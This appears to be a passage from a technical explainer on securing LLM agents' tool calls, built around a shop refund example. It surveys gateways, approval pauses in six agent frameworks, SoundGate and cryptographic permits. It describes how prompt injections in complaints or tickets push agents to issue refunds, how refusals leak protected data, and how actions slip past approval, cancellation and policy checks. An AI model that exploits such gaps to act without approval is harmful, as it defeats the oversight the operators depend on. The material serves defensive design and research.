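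In the shop, `send_refund` and the payment key would move out of the agent's process and behind the gateway. The agent could still ask for a refund of 900 euros, but it would have no function to call and no key for contacting the payment provider. Hostile code in the agent's process can remove a decorator, but it can't alter a gateway in another process unless the operating system gives it access. The code can still send any request to the gateway.

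### Listing and calling tools under MCP

Many gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP's *Tools* (2026) specifies that a client in the agent program sends `tools/list` to learn each tool's name, description and parameters, and `tools/call` to run one. A gateway acts as a server to the agent and as a client to the real tool servers, so it can check calls without changes to either.

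Since July 2026, MCP requests over HTTP have carried the tool's name in a header as well as in the body, which lets a gateway authorize a call without reading the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the header contains `read_complaint` and the body contains `send_refund`, a gateway that reads only the header approves one call and the server runs another. The early version of Janus had a similar fault, because it and the operating system could interpret the same call differently.

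The Model Context Protocol proposal for these headers requires any server that processes the body to reject a request whose headers don't match it. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, cautions that this protection applies only to requests that use the new version of the protocol. The shop's gateway should read the body anyway, because the refund policy depends on the amount, which is a decimal, and MCP doesn't allow decimal parameters in headers.

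### ARM's four layers

*Causality Laundering*, by the independent researcher Mohammad Hossein Chinaei, presents a gateway called the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM). It evaluates each call in four layers:

1. Fixed limits refuse text arguments of more than 10,000 characters, paths to sensitive files, text that looks like a credential, and tools whose parameters have changed since their first use. They also stop a session from calling one tool more than 100 times.
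2. A provenance check refuses calls that depend on untrusted data.
3. Rules derived from the tool's parameters restrict fields that could carry data out. For example, a free-text field such as `note` may hold at most 100 characters.
4. The operator's policy determines which tools the session may use and with what values.

ARM forwards a call only if all four layers pass it, and the first denial ends the evaluation. This differs from Anthropic's SDK, where an allow rule could approve a call before the permission callback ran.

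For the provenance check, ARM keeps a graph of earlier events, as FORGE does. It gives each piece of data one of five trust levels, rather than marking it as tainted or not, and a call gets the lowest level of any data in its history. Fields within one result can also have different levels, so an order number can be trusted when the customer's message beside it is not.

However, the graph gives a call with no recorded inputs the highest trust level by default, so if the software fails to record a link, the call appears safer than it is. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, such a call would be untrusted.

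### What the agent learns from a refusal

Suppose the shop keeps fraud investigation files that the complaints agent is not allowed to read. Text hidden in a complaint leads the model to request the file on one customer. The gateway refuses and gives "open fraud investigation" as the reason. The agent then sends the customer an e-mail, which it is allowed to do, and mentions an investigation.

The blocked function never ran, and the agent received no data from the file. The e-mail had a valid allow decision, so the guarantee over traces holds. A check that tracks returned data also detects no violation, because the secret came from the refusal itself.

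Chinaei calls this pattern causality laundering. The refusal changes a later call that has an outside effect, yet no returned data connects the two. An attacker might also collect many refusals that reveal little individually but together show what a system protects. As evidence that models can draw such conclusions, Chinaei cites an experiment by Jiralerspong, Kondrup and Bengio in which agents inferred from blocked actions alone that something was monitoring them.

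As a defence, ARM records each refusal in the graph and links it to the next tool call. It blocks any call that such a link leads to. ARM cannot observe the model's reasoning, so it uses the order of events as a stand-in for influence.

Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-written attacks. Blocking each one required a different feature of the graph: the link from a refusal, the history over several steps, or separate trust levels for fields. ARM blocked all three. A simpler version that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session blocked none. Each decision took less than a millisecond. The results show that the features work as designed, but Chinaei reports no false-positive rate and no large test in which a frontier model chose the calls.

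The test of refusals is also less convincing than it looks. In it, ARM refuses to open a password file, then blocks an e-mail stating that the file exists. But the first layer refuses that path because of its name, before anything contacts the tool server, so it would refuse even if the file did not exist. The refusal therefore reveals ARM's rule and nothing about the file. A refusal can leak protected data only if the decision or the stated reason depends on that data, as in the fraud example.

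As a simpler defence, the gateway should decide from the request alone where possible, and give the same reply for a forbidden record as for one that doesn't exist. But if, for example, the gateway refuses refunds above the amount a customer paid, repeated requests can narrow down that amount even when the gateway gives no reason, so the shop would also have to limit the number of attempts.

Chinaei acknowledges that ARM's rule can block harmless calls that happen to follow a refusal and can miss a leak that comes several calls later. Worse, the published algorithm, taken literally, could block every call for the rest of the session after one denied request. Each call blocked for following a refusal is itself a refusal, which ARM links to the next call. *PACE* (2026), a later monitor, avoids this problem by leaving refused calls out of the graph it uses for decisions, but that graph can't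 show that a refusal influenced a later call.

Refusals that give a reason can also help honest agents. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a guardrail with formally verified rules, compares refusals with and without reasons. Across five models, giving reasons cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719, partly because agents repeated the same request less often. Agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of denied cases, compared with 5.5% without reasons. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

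Many of these recoveries need another tool call immediately after the refusal, such as looking up a user, and ARM would block that call. A reasonable compromise is to include the agent's own arguments and the rule in the explanation, such as "verify the customer's identity first", but nothing from the protected record. The gateway's developer should assume that the model will read the explanation, because under the MCP specification clients should pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct itself.

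### Hidden tools, narrower grants and filtered responses

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, describe a gateway that also checks what the tools return. They work at the software company Redpanda, which uses a fuller version of the design in production. Three of the design's rules would improve most gateways.

The gateway has to check each tool call, even when blocked tools are hidden from the agent's list. MCP servers may return a shorter list to a client with fewer permissions, but listing and calling are separate requests, so a caller that knows a hidden tool's name can still request it.

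Shorter tool lists still help the model make better choices. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways with up to 1,500 irrelevant tools added. Some show the agent every tool at once, and others make it search for the tools it needs. With GPT-5.4, indirect attacks succeeded substantially less often through the gateways with search, almost entirely because the model was misled by fewer malicious tools. Search therefore makes a bad request less likely, but it doesn't block a bad request once the model makes it.

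The second rule is that a policy for one agent may only narrow what the owner of the data has granted. Suppose the shop's owner policy limits refunds to what the customer paid, and the complaints agent's policy limits them to 50 euros. On an order of 90 euros, that agent can refund at most 50. If a developer raises the agent's limit to 500, the maximum becomes 90, because the gateway always applies the lower limit.

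The same approach covers records and fields. The agent receives only those that both policies permit, so the order of the rules doesn't matter. The rule cannot correct an owner policy that is too permissive. It also requires the platform to attach the agent's identity to each call, outside the arguments. Otherwise, an agent could escape its narrower policy by claiming to be a different agent.

The third rule is to check responses. A permitted request for a customer complaint may return a password the customer pasted into the complaint, or an instruction aimed at the model. Millstone and colleagues' gateway first removes records the agent isn't allowed to see, then removes or masks fields, and finally masks patterns such as credentials in the remaining text. To remove fields, the gateway needs a description of the fields a tool returns. In a 2026 count that Millstone and colleagues cite, only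 234 of 1,856 MCP tools declared their output fields. For the others, someone has to write the description and keep it up to date.

### What the gateway prevented in tests

Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version that uses plain HTTP instead of MCP. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. They worked on 71 tasks with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which track issues and service requests, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison was between agents with six data-handling rules in their prompt and the same agents behind the gateway.

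| Outcome | No rules | Six rules in the prompt | Six rules and the gateway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change in the simulated system | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these three failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
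| Permitted work completed without a leak or failure | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The rules in the prompt mostly changed what the agents wrote at the end, when more than half of them had already received the protected data. The gateway acted earlier and reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9) when Millstone and colleagues weighted each group of related tasks equally. In a separate test with Sonnet, a second model reviewed the agent's messages instead. Failures still occurred in 58.6% of trials because the reviewer couldn't undo a change or take data back from the agent.

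Another test with Sonnet added the gateway's controls in steps. Controls on calls and whole records prevented failures in 46.7% of trials. Removing fields as well raised this to 69.4%, adding field masking and write restrictions raised it to 88.6%, and masking patterns in text raised it to 100%. Much of the protection therefore came from changing the contents of permitted responses, which a gateway that only allows or denies calls cannot do.

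The fall in fulfilled tasks is harder to interpret. The policy denied or held the requested operation in 12 of the 71 tasks, and the agents could not fulfil any of those tasks. Only five tasks needed no intervention, so the experiment can't show how often the gateway would obstruct ordinary work. Two language models judged whether the agents had fulfilled their tasks, and they disagreed in about 13% of cases. A fault in the simulated systems affected 116 trials in the main comparison, but excluding these trials changed the reduction in failures only from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

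Some information still got past the gateway. In four of 1,065 trials with the full set of controls, the final answer contained a protected e-mail address that the agent had never received but had worked out from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the agent filtered records by a hidden field and learned about its contents from the number of matches. Like the refusal in the fraud example, the count depended on data that the gateway was withholding. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding counts, setting a minimum group size or limiting related queries, but they tested none of these. Filtering can also mislead an agent, which may treat a partial list as complete, but a warning that something is missing can reveal that protected data exists.

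### The payment key and the routes around the gateway

A gateway protects refunds only if nothing else can reach the payment provider. Chinaei calls this an operational assumption that code alone cannot guarantee. In the shop, it could fail in several ways:

- An old copy of the payment key may remain in the agent's settings. The shop should give the gateway a new key and cancel the old one.
- The tool server may run on the agent's machine. *AgentBound* (2025) notes that many MCP servers run as subprocesses of the agent and inherit its operating-system privileges. If the server can read the payment key from a file, an agent with a shell tool probably can too. The server should run under a different account or on another machine.
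- `close_complaint` can still call `send_refund` inside the tool server, so the refund needs its own check there.
- MCP servers can also supply documents and prompts, through requests other than `tools/call`. Millstone and colleagues' prototype does not cover these, and a gateway has to check them separately or block them.

The shop can set network rules that let only the gateway contact the payment provider, which closes routes that nobody has listed. A later section covers these rules.

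Moving the key to the gateway also concentrates risk there. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) points out that systems behind an MCP server authorize requests by the server's identity and cannot identify which agent made them. If the shop's gateway uses one key for everything, the payment provider cannot distinguish the complaints agent from the accounting agent, and a mistake in the gateway's policy can expose everything the key permits. The shop should give the refund tool a key that can issue refunds but not change payout accounts. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a similar separation at GitHub, where the MCP server for agents is read-only and a separate job with its own permissions handles writes.

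The gateway in *Bounded Agents* (2026) supplements the backend's own authorization. It also refuses any action if it cannot write to its audit log. For the shop, this would mean that no refund goes unrecorded, but a log failure would stop all refunds until someone repaired the log.

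## Approval pauses that did not stop the action: a test of six agent frameworks

A gateway can decide most refunds immediately, but the shop may want a manager to approve the large ones. Agent frameworks support this by pausing the run until a person answers. Most also let a program cancel a run or give it a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a single-author preprint from July 2026, tested whether actions stop when six widely used open-source frameworks pause, cancel or time out a run. In every framework, some action took effect when it should have been stopped.

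### Four clauses of an implied contract

Khan argues that the names and documentation of these features imply a contract with four clauses:

- **Approval:** an action that needs approval has no effect while the decision is open.
- **Rejection:** a rejected action never takes effect.
- **Resumption:** resuming a run does not repeat an effect that has already happened.
- **Cancellation or timeout:** once the framework reports that a run has stopped, the run causes no further effects.

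The first two clauses follow from the guarantee over traces, which requires an allow decision before every execution. The third matches the guarantee's rule that each decision permits only one execution. The fourth means that stopping a run withdraws any permission the run still had.

The frameworks' developers never explicitly promised all of this. LangGraph's documentation even states that an interrupted step restarts from its beginning, which can break the third clause. Khan therefore describes his findings as mismatches with an implied contract and leaves it to the maintainers to say which are bugs.

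### A refund that runs beside the approval

Frameworks save time by running independent branches of work in parallel. Suppose the shop's workflow has one branch that asks a manager to approve a settlement and another that issues the refund. The developer assumes that the pause will hold both. Instead, the following happens:

1. The framework starts both branches in the same step.
2. The first branch reaches the approval request and suspends itself.
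3. The second branch keeps running and calls `send_refund(A-1001, 900)`. The payment provider accepts the request.
4. The step ends, and the framework returns control to the shop's program, which shows the manager the question.
5. The manager rejects the settlement, but the money has gone.

Khan calls this a sibling leak. A faster answer from the manager could not prevent it, because the refund goes out before the program can pass on any answer. When he varied the pause from zero to two seconds, the action took effect during the pause every time. In a demonstration with a real web request, the request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

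The leak appeared in all five tested implementations that can ask for approval before an action: LangGraph 1.2.7, LangGraph.js 1.4.7, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. They represent four separate designs, since LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph. The tests used scripted actions instead of a live model, so the results do not depend on a model's choices.

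The sixth framework, CrewAI 1.15.1, asks for human feedback after a tool has run. It has no approval step before the tool runs, so Khan counts it as neither a failure nor a success on this point.

To find out which actions run despite an approval pause, he generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph. Each was a tree of three to eight nodes, with one approval request and up to three nodes that caused effects. LangGraph works in rounds, and in each round it runs every node that is ready.

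| Position of the effect | Ran during the pause |
| --- | --- |
| On a parallel branch, in the same round as the approval request | 577 of 577 |
| On a parallel branch, in a later round | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval request, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

The last row matters most for the shop. An approval request placed directly before `send_refund` on the same branch does hold the refund, but actions that run in parallel with the request can still go ahead before approval. For example, in the OpenAI Agents SDK, a call that needs approval waits while another call from the same model turn runs. A shop that requires approval for each dangerous tool is therefore much safer than one that expects a single approval request to pause the whole run.

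### How often models cause the leak

A leak can happen only if the model requests a dangerous action together with something else. Khan measured this with live models on three tasks that had already produced such requests. His LangGraph workflow put the approval request on one branch and the dangerous action on the other.

The action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened in 133 of GPT-4o's 300 runs, 56 of Llama 3.3 70B's, 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and none of the DeepSeek model's. It happened every time a model requested the calls together, which Khan acknowledges was almost certain given the earlier tests. Khan chose both the tasks and the workflow layout, so the total is weak evidence of how often agents' actions run before approval in ordinary use.

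A broader set of ten tasks gave lower rates. GPT-4o combined a dangerous call with a harmless one in 14% of the runs in which it made the dangerous call, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. Three other models almost never did, but their low rates could not be a sign of caution. When Khan removed the dangerous tool, they still made no combined calls in 90 trials, whereas GPT-4o made them in 12 of 15. Khan had reached the three models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. When he used a different provider, Llama's rate rose to 8%.

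The pattern was different on more realistic tasks. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls from GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then make changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns that included a call needing approval also included a harmless lookup. But GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 such turns, while Claude never did.

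How often a model requests several actions at once depends on the task. Given jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also encourage this behavior. When a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. All 121 refunds ran during the approval pause.

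Public bug reports only partly support this finding. Khan found 13 reports by other people of stops that failed. Five of them involved parallel approvals, but none of those five describes an action that took effect while an approval was pending. The leak is probably uncommon in everyday use, though the frameworks do nothing to limit how often it happens.

### Resuming, cancelling and running out of time

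In all six frameworks, an effect could still happen after a cancellation. Only some repeated an effect after resuming or let one happen after a reported timeout, which suggests that better designs are possible.

| Framework | Repeated an effect after resuming | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a reported timeout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
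| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | Not tested | Yes, on a worker thread | No, but it reported the timeout late |

An action can be repeated when the same step performs it and then asks a person for input. Suppose a step refunds 90 euros and then asks the manager whether to add a voucher. After the manager answers, LangGraph runs the step again from the top and refunds another 90 euros. The three frameworks with a "no" in this column keep a record of completed work and reuse it.

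According to LlamaIndex's *durable workflows*, completed steps do not run again, but a step that was under way when the program saved its state starts over. The documentation therefore tells developers to make a step's side effects safe to repeat. If the program saves its state after the refund but before the step ends, the shop could still pay twice.

Crashes cause a related problem. According to LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, the framework's "sync" setting writes every checkpoint (a saved copy of the run's state) before the next step begins. Khan reported to the project that this setting did not guarantee the order in which LangGraph saved a task's results and the checkpoint that replaced them. After a crash at the same point, the effect was repeated on one computer but not on another.

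Cancellation fails in Python when a slow tool runs as an ordinary function on a separate thread, because Python can interrupt a coroutine while it waits but cannot safely stop a thread. The framework reports the run as cancelled to the caller, and the thread then finishes the refund. In JavaScript, even ordinary asynchronous code kept running after the cancellation. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports the same behaviour in another agent program. In all three trials, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the message "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect.

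The frameworks differ more in how they handle timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. CrewAI waited for the late tool to finish before reporting the timeout. The OpenAI Agents SDK will not start if a developer puts a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt, which at least reveals the problem before any money moves.

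Khan also tested Temporal, a popular engine built for long-running workflows. It did not repeat completed work, but a parallel effect still ran while another branch waited for approval. This behavior does not contradict Temporal's documentation.

### Replication and replies

As of November 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the full test, and no framework's maintainers appear to have replied publicly to the preprint. A LangGraph maintainer had already opened an issue about steps with several pending approvals, and the project had merged a partial fix. Khan says that several developers reproduced his report about crashes in the "sync" setting and that three proposed fixes followed.

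*Resume Means Resume* (2026), a follow-up on resumption, is by the same author, so it is not independent confirmation. It does point out that CrewAI's documentation says restoring a run does not repeat completed work, while LlamaIndex's tells developers to prepare for repetition.

*When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested LangChain's approval feature, among others. The feature worked on the normal route. On routes that went directly to the tools, some calls ran before anyone was asked to approve them, and one ran after a person had rejected it.

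In another program, DeepSeek Harness, the same team found that a routine settings change put the approval plug-in ahead of the policy plug-in. A person then approved an edit that the policy prohibited, and the edit ran without a policy check. In the shop, the equivalent would be a manager approving a refund for more than the customer paid, and the refund going through without a check against the rule that prohibits it.

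An approved action can also fail to run. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested parallel approvals in version 2.14.0 of Google's ADK. When one message contained the answers to two requests, an approved action could get lost. This did not happen when each answer came in its own message.

### Why the scheduler cannot provide everything

It might seem that a framework could fix the leak with a better scheduler. Khan argues that no framework can have all of the following at once:

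- A pause holds back every effect in the step until somebody decides.
- Parallel branches of the step can cause effects independently.
- The scheduler that runs the step enforces the pause.

The argument assumes that an approval request suspends only its own branch and that the answer cannot arrive until the step returns control to the program. A refund on another branch can then be ready to go out before the request is answered. If nothing delays the refund, it goes out before the decision. If the step's scheduler delays it, the same rule must delay every other branch with an effect, so effects no longer happen in parallel. The only remaining option is for a component outside the step's schedule to hold the refund and release it after the decision.

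The reasoning is sound but close to a matter of definition, and Khan calls it a description of the design options, not a formal impossibility theorem. Giving up parallel effects is a legitimate choice. The *Agentao* runtime seems to do so, since it completes permission checks and confirmations before it executes a batch of calls. An agent that issues a few refunds an hour would lose little by doing the same.

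The separate component could be part of the framework, but Khan puts it outside so that it can serve several frameworks and does not depend on each project accepting and maintaining a fix.

### How SoundGate decides

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small program that runs in its own process. A wrapper around each dangerous tool sends SoundGate a request and carries out the action only if the answer is "release". If SoundGate does not respond, the wrapper refuses the action. SoundGate controls when and how many times an action may happen, but the shop still needs its own refund policy.

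Each request contains the name of the run, an idempotency key and a flag that says whether the effect needs approval. An idempotency key is a label that stays the same when software retries an action, which makes the repeat recognizable. The run and the key together identify the effect. SoundGate then goes through these checks in order:

1. If the program has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
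3. If somebody has rejected this effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it and wait for a decision.
5. Otherwise, record the effect as released and answer "release".

The answers depend on what SoundGate has recorded:

| State | How it arises | What happens to another request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held | The effect needs a decision that nobody has made | The effect stays held |
| Released | A person approved the effect, or it needed no approval | SoundGate refuses the duplicate |
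| Rejected | A person said no | SoundGate refuses again |
| Cancelled (whole run) | The program stopped the run | SoundGate refuses every effect from that run |

SoundGate handles cancellation first so that it overrides everything else. When a run is cancelled, SoundGate drops any effects it was holding for that run, and a later approval cannot revive them. This prevents a fault that *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes, where a late click on "Allow" runs a step after somebody has stopped the agent.

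Each decision must carry a code computed with a secret key, so a caller without that key cannot approve its own refund. The shop should keep the key out of the agent's process, because hostile code running there could read it.

SoundGate does not record whether a run is paused, so it releases any effect that is not flagged as needing approval, even while another branch is waiting for the manager. It prevents the sibling leak by requiring a decision on the refund itself, whichever branch the refund is on. Lookups and other harmless work can continue during the wait, but if a developer forgets to flag a dangerous tool as needing approval, the pause will not stop it.

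### One refund through pause, rejection and retry

Suppose a complaint leads the model to request a refund of 900 euros in run 17. The shop requires approval for refunds and uses the key `refund:A-1001:900`.

1. The wrapper submits the request. Run 17 is active and SoundGate has no earlier record of this effect, so it holds the refund. The wrapper does not contact the payment provider.
2. The framework pauses for the manager while another branch continues to read the order history.
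3. The manager rejects the refund, and SoundGate changes its state from held to rejected.
4. The framework resumes and restarts the step. The wrapper submits the same run and key, and SoundGate refuses at the third check.

If the manager had approved, SoundGate would have released the refund once. The restarted step would have failed the second check, so the customer would not have received another 900 euros.

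All of this depends on the key. Khan gives `refund:{order_id}` as an example, but that key would not work well for the shop. SoundGate receives neither the arguments nor the amount, so a decision under that key would cover any refund for order A-1001, whatever the amount. After the manager rejected a refund of 900 euros, SoundGate would also refuse a proper refund of 90 euros in the same run. If the key includes the amount, a request for 890 euros counts as a new effect, and the manager has to decide again.

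Some frameworks supply an identifier for each tool call. If SoundGate used it as a key, it would fail to detect a repeated call whenever the framework created a new identifier on restarting a step. An effect that needs approval would go back to the manager, and any other effect would happen twice.

SoundGate also recognizes repeats only within a run. If the customer complains again tomorrow and the agent starts run 18, the same refund counts as a new effect, so the refund policy has to check what the shop has already paid.

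SoundGate can also make the opposite error and block a retry that should go through. If the wrapper crashes after SoundGate returns "release" but before the provider receives the request, the retry looks like a duplicate and SoundGate blocks it. The customer then gets nothing until somebody checks with the provider. For payments this is usually the less harmful error, because the shop can still send money it owes.

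### What was proved and what was tested

Khan proved that a mathematical model of SoundGate's decision logic obeys four rules. It holds effects that need approval until somebody decides, never releases a rejected effect, never releases the same effect twice, and refuses everything from a cancelled run. One proof covers requests that arrive one at a time, and another covers any number of runs and keys. He also used a program to check every possible order of requests, decisions and cancellations in small cases. The largest case had about 75 million states, and none broke the rules.

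These results are about the model, but the shop would run a program written in Rust. Khan gave both the same 12 million random operations and found no difference in their answers or recorded states. A separate tool tried every legal ordering of two threads in small tests of the Rust code. These tests are strong evidence that the program follows the model, but not a proof. The network code, Rust's standard library and the operating system remain part of the trusted computing base.

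Khan also fixed two errors found during development. A random test showed that one effect could be released twice, and the search through the model's states showed that a late rejection could mark an already released effect as rejected.

With SoundGate in place, he repeated the 1,200 runs with live models, and no dangerous action ran during a pause. He also reran the scripted tests, and SoundGate blocked every failure he had measured in the six frameworks. The wrapper took 22 lines of Python. In a large codebase, finding every tool that needs one is likely to take much longer than writing the wrapper.

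SoundGate adds little delay. It took a median of 53 microseconds to make a decision when it kept its records only in memory. When it wrote each change to disk before answering, so that the records would survive a crash, the median was roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. In that mode it handled about 12,000 requests per second from 128 simultaneous clients. These figures exclude the time a person takes to decide.

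Khan tested whether SoundGate harms ordinary work on 20 τ-bench retail tasks, with every change approved immediately. SoundGate released all 20 requested changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. The task score was worse with SoundGate than without it in five cases and better in three. Khan attributes these differences to randomness in the models. That is plausible because SoundGate refused nothing, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small effect on success.

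### Does the proof assume the answer?

The four rules hold only if SoundGate checks every dangerous action and returns a decision before the action runs. A critic could object that the proof therefore establishes very little, because a gate will obviously block the actions it refuses if its decisions are always followed.

Khan replies that the gate's own behaviour is not obvious, because it has to give consistent answers when a retry, an approval and a cancellation arrive at almost the same moment, and again after a crash. The two errors are good evidence for this, since both were in the gate and would have remained even if every tool had checked with the gate before acting. This is a reason to value the proof, but the proof still assumes that every tool does check first.

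Khan has a better answer to a stronger version of the objection, which is that actions in these frameworks already run despite the pause, so there is no reason to expect SoundGate to stop them. The pause is part of the scheduler, which may run another branch at any time, whereas the wrapper is part of the tool, and its code contacts the payment provider only after it receives "release". A refund inside the wrapper therefore cannot go through before then, whatever order the scheduler runs the branches in.

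SoundGate cannot block a refund made outside its wrapper. If `close_complaint` calls the original `send_refund`, SoundGate never receives a request, and its proof does not cover the payment. Khan supplies a program that searches source code for such calls, but it misses calls to functions chosen at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries. He also tested SoundGate with operating-system limits on a tool's network and file access, which a later section covers. With those limits, if a developer forgets a wrapper, the tool fails with a connection error the first time it runs, and the refund does not go out.

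## An allow decision tied to one exact call

A SoundGate approval applies to a label, not to exact arguments, so approving a $40 refund may let a $400 refund through. To prevent this, the allow decision must specify the exact call it covers. It must also be kernel-owned, meaning only the authorization kernel can create it and callers cannot forge, alter or reuse it.

### From `True` to a permit

The decorator shown earlier does not pass its verdict to other code, because that code could change it. Even an unchanged `True` does not record who approved the refund, which refund they meant or when they approved it, so other code can use it later or for a different order. The code that runs the tool may also ignore the value. Mellafe Zuvic notes that a callback's return value in LangChain is not a veto that fails closed, so the refund may still run after a developer's check returns `False`.

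A permit contains the missing information, and two methods from cryptography protect it. A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, changing one digit of the input gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. A digest can therefore reveal that an amount has changed, but not who approved it, because anyone can compute the digest of a 400-dollar refund.

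A message authentication code (MAC) can reveal whether a permit has been changed. It is a short value computed from the data and a secret key, commonly using HMAC, which is built on a hash function. The kernel computes the code over the whole permit. Anyone with the same key can recompute the code and compare, but a caller without the key cannot produce a valid code for a permit it has changed. Like SoundGate's key, this one must stay out of the agent's process.

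### A permit for 40 dollars

Suppose an American customer complains about order A-2040, and in run 42 the model requests a refund of 40 dollars. Version 12 of the policy permits refunds of up to 50 dollars. The kernel issues this permit:

```
run               42
tool              send_refund
arguments_digest  SHA-256 of {"amount":"40.00","currency":"USD","order":"A-2040"}
policy_version    12
expires           14:05:30
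number            7f3a91c2
code              HMAC of all the fields above, with the kernel's key
```

The number is a one-time number, which the kernel never issues twice. Just before the payment, the code that guards `send_refund` does the following:

1. It recomputes the MAC and compares it with the one in the permit.
2. It confirms that the permit names `send_refund` and that nobody has cancelled run 42.
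3. It compares the policy version with the current one and the expiry time with the clock.
4. It hashes the arguments it is about to use and compares the result with the digest.
5. It checks that the number is unused and marks it as used, in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies that arrive together could both pass.
6. It sends the request to the payment provider.

Any mismatch ends the process before the provider receives anything.

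| What happens before the payment | Why the refund does not run |
| --- | --- |
| The caller changes the amount to 400 dollars | The arguments do not match the digest |
| The caller changes the amount and the digest | The permit does not match its MAC |
| The caller presents the permit again after a refund | The number is already used |
| The shop lowers the limit to 30 dollars, which creates policy version 13 | The permit names version 12 |
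| The request waits in a queue until 14:06 | The permit has expired |

After a policy change, the kernel can decide again. Under the new limit, it denies the 40-dollar call. If version 13 had changed only the rules for payout accounts, the kernel would issue a new permit, and the call would run a few milliseconds later.

The facts behind a decision can change even when the policy stays the same. For example, another refund might go out first and leave the customer with only 10 dollars to claim. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a control layer for agents whose permits also include a digest of the system state that the kernel used. If that state includes earlier refunds, the digest no longer matches after the new refund, and the kernel has to decide again. *PACE* points out that when approved calls overlap, fixing the policy version doesn't fix the state in which they run, so the system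 must reserve what each call needs. The shop would therefore set aside 40 dollars of the refundable amount when it issues the permit.

Fatmi also lets an operator revoke a permit before it is used. Revocation can't reverse a payment that has already been made, and it works only if it reaches the tool before the tool acts on the permit. A short expiry limits how long a tool that hasn't received the revocation can still act.

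When a manager approves the refund in Faramesh, the system records the approval as part of its state, then evaluates the policy again to decide whether to allow the refund. If the shop prohibited the refund while the manager was deciding, this second evaluation denies it. Checking the policy after approval would have prevented the fault in DeepSeek Harness, where an approved edit ran without a policy check.

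### Replays and repeated effects

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a test of replay, using permits that contained an argument hash and a one-time number. The test presented each permit again immediately after a model had used it, and the checker rejected all 452 repeats. Every repeat took place within one process, so the result does not cover a restart. If the list of used numbers exists only in memory, a restart erases it, and any unexpired permit works again. The shop should write each number to disk before it contacts the provider, and can delete the number once the permit has expired.

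A list of used numbers also can't detect a new permit for an old action. Suppose the agent has already refunded the customer but mistakenly requests the refund again. The kernel issues a second permit with a new number, `send_refund` accepts it, and the customer receives 80 dollars in total. Each permit was valid and used once, so the guarantee over traces still holds. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) therefore uses the user, operation, complete arguments and target to identify an authorization, and limits how often the action may happen, however many permits the kernel issues.

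Faramesh is stricter and lets the digest of an action be used for only one execution. Fatmi sent a million identical requests from 64 parallel workers, and none caused a second execution. But this rule can block a legitimate refund. If the customer bought two identical items and returns them a week apart, both refunds have the same order number and amount. Fatmi lets policies permit repeats of chosen actions, but the digest then can't distinguish a retry from a new refund. The shop could instead include a return number in the arguments, as long as its returns system assigns the number and the model can't invent one.

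Even with perfect bookkeeping, the shop can't control what happens at the payment provider. *PACE* points out that single use limits how often a permit is spent, but not how often the outside effect occurs. Before sending a call, *PACE* records that it is about to do so. After a crash, it retries only if it can prove that the call was never sent. Otherwise, the shop has to ask the provider.

### One standard form for equivalent calls

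Two programs can write the same refund differently, for example with the amount as `40` or `"40.00"`, or with the fields in a different order. The two versions then have different digests. If this happened between the kernel and the tool, the mismatch would stop a legitimate refund, which is inconvenient but safe. It is worse if the difference hides a repeated refund, or if a rule that forbids one way of writing the refund misses another.

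Fatmi avoids this by putting every action into a standard form, called its canonical form, before the kernel decides:

1. A parser extracts what matters for the action and discards the model's explanations.
2. The software fills in default values, replaces synonyms with one agreed term and puts the fields in a fixed order.
3. It hashes the result.
4. The kernel evaluates the policy on the standard form, and the permit contains its digest.

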